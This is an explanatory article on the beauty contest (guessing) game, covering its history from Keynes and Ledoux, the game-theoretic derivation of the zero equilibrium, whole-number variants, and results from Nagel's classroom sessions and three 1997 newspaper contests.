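# Unraveling in beauty contest games: why guesses move toward zero, and what the experiments show

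## What is the beauty contest game, and where does it come from?

In the beauty contest game, all members of a group pick a number from 0 to 100 at the same time. The person whose number is closest to a fixed fraction of the group's average, most often two thirds, wins a prize. Economists also call it the guessing game. It belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which the best choice depends on what other people do, and to experimental economics, in which researchers have people play such games for real money. The name comes from John Maynard Keynes, who in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936) compared professional investors to newspaper readers entering a competition to pick the prettiest faces.

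Perfectly rational players who were sure of one another's rationality would all pick zero. Real groups almost never do that the first time they play. If the same people play several rounds and see the results after each one, their guesses drop toward zero.

### The rules, and one round with numbers

Most later work starts from the rules the economist Rosemarie Nagel used in her experiments for *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995). The organizer announces a multiplier, p, which is usually 1/2 or 2/3. Every player writes down a number between 0 and 100 without seeing anyone else's. The organizer multiplies the average of all the guesses by p to get the target. Whoever is closest to the target wins a prize whose size doesn't depend on the winning number. Players who tie split the prize, and everyone else gets nothing.

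Suppose five people play with p = 2/3 and guess 12, 22, 33, 45 and 68. The average guess is 36, so the target is 2/3 of 36, or 24. The player who guessed 22 is closest and wins.

A player's own guess is part of the average, so changing it also moves the target a little. If the player who guessed 33 had instead guessed 24, the target in the actual round, they would still have lost to the guess of 22, because the average would have dropped to 34.2 and the target to 22.8. A guess of 23 would have beaten 22, since the average would have been 34 and the target about 22.7. This effect matters in a group of five but hardly at all in a large group.

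### Four ideas from game theory

A best reply is the guess that does best against what a player expects the others to choose. For the player at 33, facing guesses of 12, 22, 45 and 68, any number above 22 and below about 23.45 would have won outright, so there was a small band of best replies and not just one. The number that hits the target exactly is

p × (M − 1) / (M − p) × (the average of the others' guesses),

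where M is the number of players. Here that comes to about 22.6. With fifteen players and an average of 50 among the others, the formula gives 32.6, while simply taking two thirds of 50 gives 33.3. Nagel saw no sign that her players attempted the exact calculation, and most writers on the game use p times the expected average as the best reply.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of guesses, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own guess. The five guesses above are not an equilibrium, because the player at 33 could have won by switching to 23. If all five players guess zero, they are in equilibrium and share the prize. If one of them moved up to 10, the average would become 2 and the target 1.33, so the four still at zero would split the prize and the one who moved would get nothing. For any p below 1, everyone guessing zero is the only Nash equilibrium.

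The guess of 68 has a different defect. Even if all five players said 100, the target would be 66.67, so it can never be higher than that. Economists call a guess above 66.67 weakly dominated, meaning that some other guess (here 66.67) never does worse and sometimes does better. If one opponent says 67 and the other three say 100, for instance, a player wins with 66.67 and loses with 68. The dominance is only weak because the two guesses often earn the same amount, usually nothing. Some experimenters instead pay every player according to how close they came to the target. The higher guess then always earns less, which makes the dominance strict, as Benhabib, Duffy and Nagel (2019) note in *(De)-Anchoring Beliefs in Beauty Contest Games*.

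A rational player can rule out numbers above 66.67 without any beliefs about the other players. To rule out 50, the player must believe that the others are rational too and will stay at or below 66.67. Ruling out still lower numbers requires beliefs about what the others believe. Common knowledge of rationality means that everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This is a much stronger assumption than rationality alone, because a perfectly rational player who doubts the others' reasoning may have good reason to guess well above zero.

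### From Keynes to the laboratory

Keynes was writing about share prices. He thought that most professional investors used their skill mainly to guess how the market would value a share a few months later, and made little effort to work out what the investment would earn over its whole life. He did not think this foolish, because it makes no sense to pay 25 for a share you believe is worth 30 if you also believe the market will price it at 20 in three months.

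Keynes's illustration was a newspaper competition in which readers chose the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize went to the reader whose choice came nearest to the average preferences of everyone who entered. To win, a reader has to set aside both their own taste and their view of which faces most people really find prettiest, because the other readers are trying to win as well. They have to concentrate instead on "anticipating what average opinion expects the average opinion to be". Keynes called this the third degree, and he believed that some people practise the fourth, fifth and higher degrees.

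In the terms of the guessing game, this competition has p = 1, because players try to match the average itself. Mauersberger, Nagel and Bühren (2019) point out in *Bounded rationality in Keynesian beauty contests* that any face can be an equilibrium, because a player who picks a different face from everyone else earns nothing. Players therefore have a different sort of problem. They need to settle on the same answer out of many possible ones, and being rational is not enough to determine which one.

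Another drawback of p = 1, according to Nagel, is that the game cannot separate Keynes's degrees of reasoning. Suppose a player starts from a reference point of 50, the middle of the range, as the average of the others' guesses. Each multiplication of the reference point by p is one step of reasoning. With p = 1, the player arrives at 50 whether they take one step, two or ten. Benhabib and colleagues describe an experiment in which pairs of players had to match each other's number between 0 and 100. Players with no further information chose the midpoint, and nobody could tell from a guess of 50 how hard a player had thought. With p = 2/3, successive steps from 50 give 33.33, 22.22, 14.81 and so on, so a guess near 33 suggests one step and a guess near 22 suggests two.

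The earliest known game in which players try to guess a fraction of the average appeared in *Jeux & Stratégie*, a French games and puzzle magazine. In 1981 it held a competition for its readers. Almost 15,000 took part, and 4,078 of them tied for first place. The editor, Alain Ledoux, sent the winners more puzzles and, to avoid another mass tie, ended with a new kind of question. Each player had to name a whole number between 1 and 1,000,000,000, and the one closest to two thirds of the average would win. The average was about 134.8 million, equivalent to between 13 and 14 on a scale of 0 to 100, which made the target just under 90 million. The average was low for a first attempt, but these players had just solved a round of puzzles and knew their rivals had too.

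Economists then forgot about Ledoux for about three decades. They rediscovered him by accident when he took part in an online beauty contest that Christoph Bühren and Björn Frank ran with more than 6,000 chess players. Bühren, Frank and Nagel (2012) call him the game's "forgotten inventor" in *A Historical Note on the Beauty Contest*.

In economics, the game became known through the game theorist Hervé Moulin, who used it in his 1986 textbook *Game Theory for the Social Sciences* to explain rationalizability, the idea that players should make only choices they could defend as a best reply to choices the others could defend in the same way. *Inspired and inspiring* (Nagel, Bühren and Frank, 2017) places him at the center of the game's discovery. Nagel first encountered the game as a student, in a game theory course where the economist Roger Guesnerie had the class play it as a demonstration.

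Nagel took the game into the laboratory and first reported the results in a University of Bonn discussion paper, *Experimental Results on Interactive Competitive Guessing* (Nagel, 1993). Her 1995 article in the *American Economic Review* covers ten sessions, each with 15 to 18 people in a large classroom, seated too far apart to talk. Each group played four rounds with the same multiplier, either 1/2, 2/3 or 4/3 depending on the session, for a prize of 20 German marks (about 13 dollars) per round. After every round, Nagel wrote all the guesses on the blackboard, without names, together with the average and the target. She called it a guessing game and mentioned Keynes only in passing, but the game is now named after his beauty contest, which lacks the fraction that makes the game useful.

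### Two meanings of "unraveling"

The word "unraveling" in Nagel's title comes from research on labor markets. In *Jumping the Gun* (1994), Roth and Xing studied several dozen markets and submarkets, including those for first jobs in various professions in the United States, Canada, England and Japan, and the one that assigns American college football teams to postseason bowl games. In many of these, they found that participants struck deals earlier and earlier.

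American hospitals are a good example. They began offering internships to new doctors around 1900 and competed for the best students by hiring a little before their rivals did. An article on the history of the residency market, which the AI Incident Database reposts, describes how the dates "unraveled from one year to the next", slowly at first and then faster. Hospitals had once hired near the end of the last year of medical school, but by 1944 students were arranging their internships about two years ahead.

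Each hospital in this story wants to hire only slightly before the others, not two years early. But when all of them do this, the usual hiring date moves earlier, and a hospital that wants to stay ahead must hire earlier still. A player in the guessing game with p = 2/3 is in the same position, but chooses a number instead of a date. Nagel also gives a stock market version in a 1999 note for teachers in *Classroom Expernomics*. A shareholder wants to sell just before the average shareholder does, while the price is at its peak, and if everybody reasons this way, the time of selling keeps getting earlier.

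Writers on the game use "unraveling" for two processes that are easy to confuse. The first is one player's reasoning before anyone has seen a result. A player thinks of 50, realizes that 33 would beat it, then realizes that others may have got that far too, moves to 22, and either continues or stops. The second is the fall in a group's guesses over several rounds, as when the average is 36 in one round and lower in each of the next two. The shareholder in the classroom note illustrates the first process. In the 1995 article, Nagel compares the second with labor markets.

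Guesses can unravel from round to round even if nobody ever reasons more than one step. If every player simply guesses two thirds of the last average, a first average of 36 will be followed by averages of 24, 16 and 10.7. A falling average is therefore not by itself evidence that people are thinking harder. Conversely, a single player can reason all the way to zero in the first round, guess zero, and lose to someone who guessed 22, because the group's average is still well above zero.

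### Why the game is a puzzle

When p is below 1, the only equilibrium is for everyone to guess zero in every round, because repeating the game a fixed number of times adds no new equilibrium guesses. In Nagel's sessions with p = 2/3, first-round guesses averaged about 37, and no one chose zero. By the fourth round, the median (middle) guess was between 3 and 10, depending on the session.

The prize in the beauty contest game is fixed and somebody always gets it, so the players as a group cannot gain by keeping their guesses high. Nagel stresses in the classroom note that concern for fairness and hope that others will cooperate, which explain why people depart from the theory in many laboratory games, cannot explain it here.

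The later rounds are also unusual compared with other games. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to end the game with the larger share of a pot or let the pot grow. In theory, the first player should end it at once. Nagel cites experiments on this game and on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better in any one round by betraying the other. In these experiments, play started far from equilibrium and was still far from it after many repetitions. The guessing game starts just as far from equilibrium, but within a few rounds most players guess close to the equilibrium number, which almost none of them would pick at first.

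## Why does the logic of the game lead to zero?

Game theorists can derive zero in two ways. They can eliminate guesses from the top of the range, round after round, until only zero is left. They can also check directly that no set of guesses that includes a positive number is a Nash equilibrium. Both methods give zero in the standard game with p below 1, but they rest on different assumptions about the players and can give different results when the rules allow only whole numbers.

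### Striking out guesses from the top

With p = 2/3, the target can't exceed 66.7, so 66.7 weakly dominates every guess above it. A player who lowers their guess also lowers the target, but by less. With n players, lowering a guess by 3 lowers the target by 2/n, which is at most 1. The player therefore gets at least 2 closer to the target, while rivals below the target get at most 1 closer and rivals above it get further away. So whenever a guess above 66.7 would have won or tied, 66.7 would have won outright.

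Now suppose nobody guesses above 66.7. The target can't exceed two thirds of that, or 44.4, so the same argument removes guesses between 44.4 and 66.7. The next round removes guesses above 29.6. After k rounds, the highest guess left is 100 × p^k.

| Rounds of elimination | p = 1/2 | p = 2/3 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 66.7 | 90 |
| 2 | 25 | 44.4 | 81 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 29.6 | 72.9 |
| 7 | 0.78 | 5.9 | 47.8 |
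| 12 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 28.2 |
| 44 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.97 |

The bound falls below 1 after 7 rounds with p = 1/2, after 12 with p = 2/3 and after 44 with p = 0.9. It never reaches zero in a finite number of rounds, but every positive guess is eliminated in some round, so only zero remains. If the lowest allowed guess were above zero, elimination would reach that guess in finitely many rounds.

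Nagel explains that each round of elimination after the first requires another layer of belief. In the second round, a player must believe that the others are rational. In the third, the player must also believe that the others believe this about each other, and so on. To rule out a guess of 1 when p = 2/3, a player needs eleven layers of belief in addition to their own rationality. Ruling out every positive number requires common knowledge of rationality.

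A player who trusts only the first two layers can rule out guesses above 29.6 but none below. Which of the remaining numbers to pick depends on what the player expects others to guess. A player who starts from an assumed average, such as 50, is using a different kind of reasoning from elimination.

### No equilibrium contains a positive guess

Nagel's proof that zero is the only equilibrium does not proceed in rounds. Suppose there were an equilibrium in which at least one player sometimes guesses a positive number. Let k be the highest number that anyone guesses with positive probability. The average can't be higher than k, so the target is at most p × k, which is below k. A guess of k is therefore too high, and a player who makes it can improve their chances by guessing something smaller. But in an equilibrium nobody can gain by changing only their own guess, so no such equilibrium exists.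 The proof covers players who randomize as well as players who settle on one number.

Here too, zero depends on an assumption about beliefs. Seel and Tsakas (2017), in *Rationalizability and Nash equilibria in guessing games*, point out that in a Nash equilibrium each player's beliefs about the others are correct. Nagel's proof shows that if everyone predicts everyone else correctly, no set of guesses other than all zeros can be stable. The proof does not show how players who have never met would come to predict each other correctly.

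### Why the dominance is only weak

Under the general definition in *A Logical Characterization of Iterated Admissibility* (2009), one guess strictly dominates another only if it earns more against every combination of the opponents' remaining guesses, while weak dominance allows ties.

In the beauty contest game, a losing guess earns the same whether it misses by 1 or by 60. With three or more players, every guess loses against some combination of opposing guesses, and no other guess can earn less in that case. So no guess always does better than another, as strict dominance would require. López (2001), in *On p-Beauty Contest Integer Games*, accordingly finds no strictly dominated guesses when players may choose any real number. Some writers mistakenly describe the elimination as deleting strictly dominated guesses. *Quantum Keynesian Beauty Contest with Continuous Variables* (2026), for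 example, does so while using the same bound, 100 × (2/3)^k.

The distinction changes how much one can conclude from rationality. Rationalizability, the idea Moulin used the game to teach, requires only that each guess be a best reply to other defensible guesses. Seel and Tsakas show that when players may choose any number from 0 to 100 and p is below 1, this requirement rules out only 100.

A guess of 95 wins if everyone else says 96, so it is a best reply for a player who expects that. In the same way, 96 is a best reply for someone who expects the others to say 97, and 97 for someone who expects 97.5. There is always a higher number that is still below 100, so these justifications can continue without end. Only a guess of 100 can't be justified, because it can win a share of the prize only if somebody else also says 100, and then a slightly lower guess would have won the whole prize.

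So if being rational means only giving a best reply to some belief, common knowledge of rationality barely restricts the guesses. To get to zero, players must also avoid weakly dominated guesses. Against opponents who all guess 96, both 66.7 and 95 win, but if one of those opponents guesses 80 instead, 66.7 still wins and 95 loses. A cautious player who thinks a guess of 80 is at all possible will therefore prefer 66.7.

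But this caution is hard to reconcile with the next round of elimination. The player rejects 95 in the first round because an opponent might say 80, then treats 80 as impossible in the second. The elimination is easy to carry out on paper, but it is harder to say what a single player would have to believe for all the rounds to make sense at once.

### When a player's own guess counts

The formula for the guess that hits the target exactly takes only a few lines of algebra. Let n be the number of players, m the average of the others' guesses and x the player's own guess. All the guesses add up to x + (n − 1) × m, so the target is

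p × (x + (n − 1) × m) / n.

To hit it, x must equal this expression. Multiplying both sides by n gives n × x = p × x + p × (n − 1) × m. Moving the terms with x to one side and dividing by n − p gives

x = p × (n − 1) / (n − p) × m.

With p = 2/3 and the other players averaging 50, the guess that exactly equals two thirds of the average, including the player's own guess, is 25 with two players, 28.6 with three, 32.1 with ten and 33.2 with a hundred. The simple calculation, two thirds of 50, always gives 33.3, so it is far off only in very small groups.

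The formula also fills in a detail of the equilibrium proof. If the player at k is losing badly, a small step down may not be enough to win. But a player who hits the target exactly wins at least a share of the prize, whatever the others have guessed, so a losing player would do better by switching to that number. Nobody can therefore be losing in an equilibrium where each player settles on one number.

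The prize goes to whoever is closest to the target, so a player should maximize the chance of being closest rather than minimize the expected miss. When the others' guesses are uncertain, guessing the expected target is therefore not generally the best plan, even after allowing for one's own influence on it. Breitmoser (2010), in *Hierarchical Reasoning versus Iterated Reasoning in p-Beauty Contest Guessing Games*, shows that this also holds with more than two players.

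Suppose three people play with p = 2/3, and two of them pick numbers at random between 0 and 100. The simple calculation for the third player is two-thirds of the expected average of 50, and that guess of 33.3 wins about 67 percent of the time. A guess of 28.6, which allows for the player's own effect on the average, wins about 71.0 percent of the time. The best guess is about 25.8, which wins about 71.6 percent of the time. *More than Meets the Eye* (Müller and Schwieren, 2011) notes that the gap between the simple calculation and the true best reply matters mainly when there are few players.

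### With two players, the lower number always wins

Suppose two players guess a and b, with a lower than b. Their average is halfway between the two guesses. The target is p times the average, and since p is below 1, the target lies below the halfway point. It is closer to a than to b, so the player who guessed a wins.

With two players and any p below 1, the lower of two different guesses always wins. If one player says 0 and the other says 100 with p = 2/3, the target is 33.3. The first player misses by 33.3 and wins, because the other misses by 66.7. A player who says zero wins outright against any positive number and shares the prize against another zero, while a positive guess loses to every lower one. Zero is therefore weakly dominant, meaning that it does at least as well as any other guess whatever the opponent says, and sometimes better.

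Zero is still only weakly dominant. Against an opponent who says 60, any number below 60 wins the same prize, including 30, which hits the target exactly. But someone who says 30 loses if the opponent says 20, while someone who says zero can't lose to any number.

Grosskopf and Nagel (2007), in *Rational Reasoning or Adaptive Behavior?*, stress that a rational player in the two-person game needs no assumption about the other player's rationality. Zero is the right choice whether the opponent is a game theorist or picks numbers at random. A player therefore can't justify a positive number by saying that the other person might not have worked out the answer.

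With a third player, this guarantee disappears. If the other two guess 10 and 90, a player who guesses zero faces an average of 33.3 and a target of 22.2, so the player who guessed 10 wins. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), which uses the contrast between two-player and larger games in an experiment involving language models, notes that no guess is weakly dominant with more than two players. Among the guesses that survive the first elimination, a player's best choice depends entirely on beliefs about the others.

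### Multipliers of 1 and above

Lowering p from 0.9 to 1/2 makes the elimination faster but does not change the equilibrium. Raising p to 1 does. With two players, the target is then halfway between their guesses, so they always tie and every pair of guesses is an equilibrium. With three or more players, the game works like Keynes's competition, and everyone choosing the same number is an equilibrium, whatever the number.

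When p is above 1, the pull is upward. In the two-person game, the target lies above the halfway point between the two guesses, so the higher number always wins and the best choice is 100 instead of zero. In larger groups, according to Nagel, there are two equilibria as long as n, the number of players, is greater than 2p. In one, everyone chooses 100. With p = 4/3, the target is then about 133, and nobody can get closer to it by moving down. In the other, everyone chooses zero. A player who moves up alone to x raises the target to only p × x / n, which is closer to zero than to x, so the move loses.

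When p is above 1, no shared guess between the lowest and highest numbers is stable. If everyone says 60 and p = 4/3, the target is 80, and a player who moves to 61 wins alone. But no guess is weakly dominated, so the elimination can't start. Seel and Tsakas show that when n players choose whole numbers, only the highest number is rationalizable if p is above n/2, but every number is rationalizable if p lies between 1 and n/2. They call the second case the "experimenter's nightmare" because no participant's guess can contradict the theory. Nagel's sessions with p = 4/3 and 15 to 18 players fall in this range.

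### Whole numbers only

Many experimenters allow only whole numbers, and many players choose them even when fractions are allowed. Restricting guesses to whole numbers can add equilibria even when p is below 1.

Suppose p = 2/3, guesses must be whole numbers, and everyone chooses 1. The target is 0.67 and all the players share the prize. If one of the n players switches to 0, the average drops to (n − 1)/n and the target to two thirds of that. The switcher wins the prize outright only if the new target is below 0.5, halfway between 0 and 1. With three players, the target becomes 0.44 and the switcher wins. With four, it becomes 0.5, so everyone ties and the switcher gains nothing. With five or more, the target stays above 0.5 and the switcher loses. So everyone choosing 1 is an equilibrium in any group of four or more. To undercut 1 successfully, a player would have to choose something like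 0.7, which the rules forbid.

Everyone choosing 2 is not an equilibrium, because a player who switches to 1 wins. Before the switch, the target is 1.33, which is already closer to 1 than to 2.

López gives a general formula for p below 1. Everyone choosing the same positive whole number x is an equilibrium exactly when

x ≤ (1 − 2p/n) / (2 × (1 − p)).

Everyone choosing zero is also always an equilibrium. With seven players and p = 0.9, the right-hand side is 3.71, so the group can settle on 0, 1, 2 or 3. For p of 1/2 or less, zero is the only equilibrium. For p of 3/4 or more, there are always several equilibria if at least three people play. For values in between, whether there are several depends on the size of the group. With 16 players and p = 0.996, the group can settle on any whole number from 0 to 100.

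Players can also randomize in equilibrium. In an example from López with three players and p = 5/6, each player can toss a coin to choose between 0 and 1, and none can do better by choosing differently.

López argues that every real experiment is in effect a whole-number game, because the experimenter has to round the target. Rounding to one decimal place makes the game equivalent to a whole-number game with a range ten times as large. By this reasoning, the equilibria in Nagel's 1995 sessions with p = 2/3 were 0 and 0.1. The extra equilibrium makes no practical difference when the average guess is 37. It matters more in late rounds, when a researcher has to decide whether someone who keeps choosing a very small number has reached equilibrium or stopped just short of it.

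Eliminating weakly dominated guesses also stops before only 0 is left. With p = 2/3 and five or more players, 1 is the only best reply when everyone else guesses 1, so no other guess can weakly dominate it while the others might still choose it. The elimination therefore ends with both 0 and 1. In a large group where everyone picks either 0 or 1, 1 wins if more than three quarters of the players choose it. López also shows that players who start high and repeatedly give a best reply to the previous set of guesses end at the highest equilibrium, which here is 1.

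Restricting the game to whole numbers does make strict dominance useful to theorists. No single number strictly dominates 100, but a random choice among the lower numbers does. In Seel and Tsakas's construction, the player chooses 99 with high probability and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the numbers below 99. Choosing 99 does better than 100 whenever 100 would win a share. If 100 would win nothing, at least one of the lower numbers wins something, so the random choice still earns a little on average.

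This form of elimination is slow because it removes only one number per round. The first round removes 100 but not 99, which is still a best reply for a player who expects everyone else to say 100. The second round removes 99, the third removes 98, and so on. With p = 2/3 and a group of four or more, narrowing the range from 0–100 to just 0 and 1 takes 99 rounds. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) gives the same count for a game on the numbers 1 to 100, in which everyone ends at 1. Under weak dominance, 12 rounds were enough to bring the bound below 1. So the common classroom claim that each layer of belief in rationality cuts the range by a third holds only for players who also avoid weakly dominated guesses.

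Elimination by strict dominance takes even more rounds when the steps between allowed guesses are finer. If players may use tenths, there are about ten times as many numbers to remove, and it takes 999 rounds to leave only 0 and 0.1. As the steps shrink, the surviving guesses approach zero, but the number of rounds grows without limit. With a continuous range, the process removes 100 and then stops. This difference in the number of rounds reconciles Seel and Tsakas's two results, that almost nothing survives on a fine grid and that almost everything survives on a continuous range.

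### When zero wins

The argument for zero assumes that players can rely on one another's reasoning. In an actual game, the guess closest to the target wins, so zero wins, alone or tied with others at zero, only if the target is less than half the lowest positive guess. With p = 2/3, the average of the whole group must be below three quarters of the lowest positive guess.

A few players can be enough to keep zero from winning. If 90 people in a group of 100 say zero, nine say 20 and one says 1, the average is 1.81 and the target is 1.21. The person who said 1 wins, and the 90 who reasoned their way to the equilibrium get nothing. If that person had also said 20, the average would have been 2 and the target 1.33, and the 90 at zero would have won.

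*A Population-centric Approach to the Beauty Contest Game* (2010) studies a version where the player's own guess doesn't count in the average. It describes winning guesses by comparing how far a player has taken the reasoning with how far the rest of the group has. A player can lose by going too far as well as by stopping too soon. In the first round of Nagel's sessions with p = 2/3, the best guess was about 25. A player who had followed the elimination all the way to zero would have been further from the best guess than anyone who guessed between 1 and 49.

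## What do people guess the first time they play?

Most people first guess a number far above zero. They guess lower when the multiplier p is lower and mostly avoid dominated numbers, and many choose a number close to 50 × p or 50 × p² (33 and 22 when p = 2/3). The guesses of newspaper readers who had a week or more to think peaked near the same two numbers and also at zero.

### Ten classrooms in Bonn

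Nagel ran three of her ten sessions with p = 1/2, four with p = 2/3 and three with p = 4/3. No student took part in more than one session. Each student found an instruction sheet, a response card for each of the four rounds and a sheet for explaining their choices at their seat. They had about five minutes to think, and a session lasted about 45 minutes. The winner of each round received 20 marks, and everyone received 5 marks (about 3 dollars) for showing up.

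| First round | p = 1/2 | p = 2/3 | p = 4/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 48 | 67 | 51 |
| Average guess | 27.05 | 36.73 | 60.12 |
| Target (p × average) | 13.5 | 24.5 | 80.2 |
| 50 × p | 25 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| 50 × p² | 12.5 | 22.2 | 88.9 |

Nobody chose zero in the sessions with p below 1, and only 6 percent of the students chose a number below 10. With p = 4/3, where the two equilibria are 0 and 100, only 10 percent of the students chose 1, 99 or 100.

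Few students picked dominated numbers. With p = 1/2, where every guess above 50 is dominated, 6 percent guessed above 50 and another 8 percent guessed exactly 50. With p = 2/3, 10 percent guessed above 67, and 6 percent guessed 66 or 67. Students picking numbers at random would have guessed above 50 about half the time and above 67 about a third of the time. Nagel suggested that the students may have deliberately ruled out the dominated numbers, or may have started from a reference point so low that they never considered them.

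The students clearly paid attention to the multiplier. Guesses with p = 1/2 and p = 2/3 differ significantly at the 0.1 percent level, and guesses with p = 2/3 and p = 4/3 differ at the 0.01 percent level. But averages varied a good deal between classrooms. One group with p = 1/2 averaged 33.2, slightly more than the 32.9 of one group with p = 2/3. With only 15 to 18 people in a room, a few high guesses can move the average by several points.

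### Counting steps from 50

Nagel described these guesses by counting steps of reasoning from 50. In her terms, a player at step 0 guesses 50, perhaps because it is the average of numbers picked at random or because the midpoint stands out. A player at step n guesses 50 × p^n.

Players can't be expected to guess exactly 22.22, and all but four of the guesses were whole numbers. Nagel therefore drew an interval around each step, which she called its neighborhood. For step n, it runs from 50 × p^(n + 1/4) to 50 × p^(n − 1/4), rounded to whole numbers. When p = 2/3, the formula gives 30.1 and 36.9 for step 1, so the neighborhood is 30 to 37. The neighborhood of step 0 stops at 50 when p is below 1.

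| Step | Neighborhood, p = 1/2 | Neighborhood, p = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42–50 | 45–50 |
| 1 | 21–30 | 30–37 |
| 2 | 11–15 | 20–25 |
| 3 | 5–7 | 13–16 |

If players reason in steps from 50, relatively few guesses should fall in the gaps between neighborhoods, such as 26 to 29 when p = 2/3.

With p = 1/2 and with p = 2/3, almost half of all guesses fell in the neighborhoods of steps 1 and 2, and few fell in the gap between them. With p = 2/3, these neighborhoods contain only 14 of the 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100. Only 6 to 10 percent of the students were at step 3 or beyond.

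The neighborhoods are wide, though. With p = 2/3, the four of them cover 24 of the 38 whole numbers from 13 to 50, so 63 percent of random guesses in that range would land in one. Nagel's test accounted for this, and the guesses were still more concentrated in the neighborhoods than chance would predict, at the 5 percent level or better for each of the three multipliers. With about 50 students per multiplier, this is decent but not overwhelming evidence for the steps, and the much larger newspaper samples strengthen it.

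### Why not start from 100?

Iterated dominance starts from the top of the range, so Nagel also checked whether steps from 100 would describe the guesses as well as steps from 50. The sessions with p = 1/2 cannot show which starting point fits better, because starting from 100 gives 50, 25 and 12.5, the same numbers as starting from 50, but each is reached one step later.

The other multipliers help distinguish a starting point of 50 from one of 100. With p = 2/3, the steps from 100 are 66.7, 44.4, 29.6 and 19.8, but Nagel found that guesses did not gather only around these numbers. With p = 4/3, any step up from 100 is outside the allowed range, so a player who starts there can only stay at 100. Starting at 100 therefore doesn't explain the peaks at lower numbers. The median guess was 66, almost exactly 50 × 4/3.

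The results for p = 4/3 also count against the idea that these students eliminate dominated guesses. No guess is dominated in that game, yet steps from 50 still describe their choices. Nagel concluded that 100 is not a plausible starting point for most players, and she thought the students' written comments supported her account.

### Far from equilibrium but close to the target

With p = 1/2, the best guess in hindsight was about 13.5, which is in the neighborhood of step 2. Nearly 30 percent of the guesses fell in that neighborhood, more than in any other. With p = 2/3, the best guess was about 25, again in the neighborhood of step 2. About 25 percent of the guesses fell there, making it the second most popular neighborhood. If the students had picked whole numbers at random, only 5 or 6 percent of the guesses would have fallen in either neighborhood.

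A large minority of the students played nearly as well as anyone could have against these opponents. A student who guessed 23 with p = 2/3 was far from the equilibrium of zero but missed the target by less than 2, so distance from zero is a poor measure of how well someone played in the first round.

Step 2 did well because the average guess happened to be close to 50 × p, which put the target, p times the average, near 50 × p². With p = 2/3, the students averaged 36.7, not far from 33.3, although many guessed much higher or lower. The pattern did not hold with p = 4/3, where the average was 60, below the 66.7 of step 1, and the target of about 80 fell between steps 1 and 2.

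The best guess also depended on who was playing. In the four sessions with p = 2/3, the targets ranged from 21.9 to 26.5, so a guess that won in one classroom could easily have lost in another.

### Three newspaper contests

Students with five minutes and a prize of 13 dollars might not take the game very seriously. In June 1997, the behavioral economist Richard Thaler ran it for readers of the *Financial Times*, and Antoni Bosch-Domènech and Rosemarie Nagel ran it for readers of the Spanish business daily *Expansión*. Neither team knew about the other. Five months later, Nagel and the game theorist Reinhard Selten ran it in *Spektrum der Wissenschaft*, the German edition of *Scientific American*. *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) compares the results of the three contests, which all used p = 2/3.

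| | *Financial Times* | *Expansión* | *Spektrum* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 1,476 | 3,696 | 2,728 |
| Allowed guesses | whole numbers, 0–100 | any number, 1–100 | any number, 0–100 |
| Time to enter | 13 days | 1 week | 2 weeks |
| Prize | two club-class return tickets to New York or Chicago | 100,000 pesetas (about $800) | 1,000 marks (about $600) |
| Average guess | 18.91 | 25.47 | 22.08 |
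| Winning number | 13 | 16.99 | 14.7 |

The readers guessed lower than Nagel's students, and the winning numbers were between 13 and 17 rather than around 25. A reader had to take about one more step down from 50 than a student to win.

The three most popular choices in every contest were numbers near 33, numbers near 22 and the equilibrium. The rules differed, so the equilibrium was either 0 or 1 in the *Financial Times*, 1 in *Expansión* and 0 in *Spektrum*. On average, about 13 percent of readers chose it. A weaker peak appeared near 15, the third step of reasoning, with no notable peak between that and the equilibrium. Readers who went beyond two or three steps seem to have reasoned all the way to the equilibrium.

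The organizers had much less control than in a classroom. The *Financial Times*'s lawyer feared that a game with decimals would count as pure luck, and therefore as illegal gambling, so Thaler had to restrict readers to whole numbers. He also had to ask them to explain their choice in no more than 25 words, and judges used the explanations to break ties. The published rules included an example in which 20 won. Nagel and colleagues suspect this example pushed readers toward low numbers, because guesses above 50 were much rarer than in the other two contests.

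Without the guesses above 50, the *Financial Times* and *Spektrum* distributions show no statistically significant difference, despite the large samples. The gap of about three points between the two averages therefore comes mainly from the high guesses. Asking for reasons seems to have made little difference. In *Expansión*, where comments were optional, readers who sent one averaged 25.2 and readers who didn't averaged 25.5.

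Some readers tried to rig the result. One *Expansión* reader e-mailed friends asking them to enter 100 and pass the message on, without telling them what it was for. If enough people had obeyed, the average would have risen, and the sender would have been one of the few who knew. One of the e-mails reached the researchers, who found more guesses of 100 than they would have expected but little effect on the outcome.

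### Students, theorists and an internet newsgroup

Nagel and colleagues compared the newspaper entries with 14 smaller experiments with p = 2/3. The laboratory sample is Nagel's four Bonn sessions and one at the California Institute of Technology. The classroom and take-home samples come from the same second-year economics course at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona. The "theorists" are mainly game theorists and other economists, plus a class of game theory students.

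To compare the groups, the researchers fitted a bell curve near each of the first three steps, another near zero, and a flat distribution for the remaining guesses. The table shows the estimated percentage of players in each category.

| Sample | Players | Near 33 | Near 22 | Near 15 | Near zero | Anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 86 | 38 | 18 | 10 | 0 | 34 |
| Classroom | 138 | 20 | 27 | 9 | 14 | 31 |
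| Take-home | 119 | 22 | 12 | 36 | 7 | 23 |
| Theorists | 146 | 17 | 10 | 8 | 55 | 11 |
| Internet newsgroup | 150 | 12 | 19 | 13 | 30 | 25 |
| Newspapers | 7,889 | 11 | 23 | 12 | 27 | 27 |

The peaks stay in roughly the same places from group to group, but the number of people at each peak varies greatly. The researchers estimated the centers of the first three curves from the guesses instead of fixing them in advance. For the newspaper readers, the centers were 33.5, 22.9 and 13.5, compared with theoretical values of 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8. This result is much less open to the objection that applies to Nagel's wide intervals, which could have made a vague pattern look like steps.

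The "near zero" column includes many people who did not choose the equilibrium, because its curve is centered on 1 and is wide enough to take in guesses of 5 or more. It therefore shows 27 percent for the newspapers, where only about 13 percent chose the equilibrium. Between 20 and 40 percent of the theorists chose exactly zero, depending on the group.

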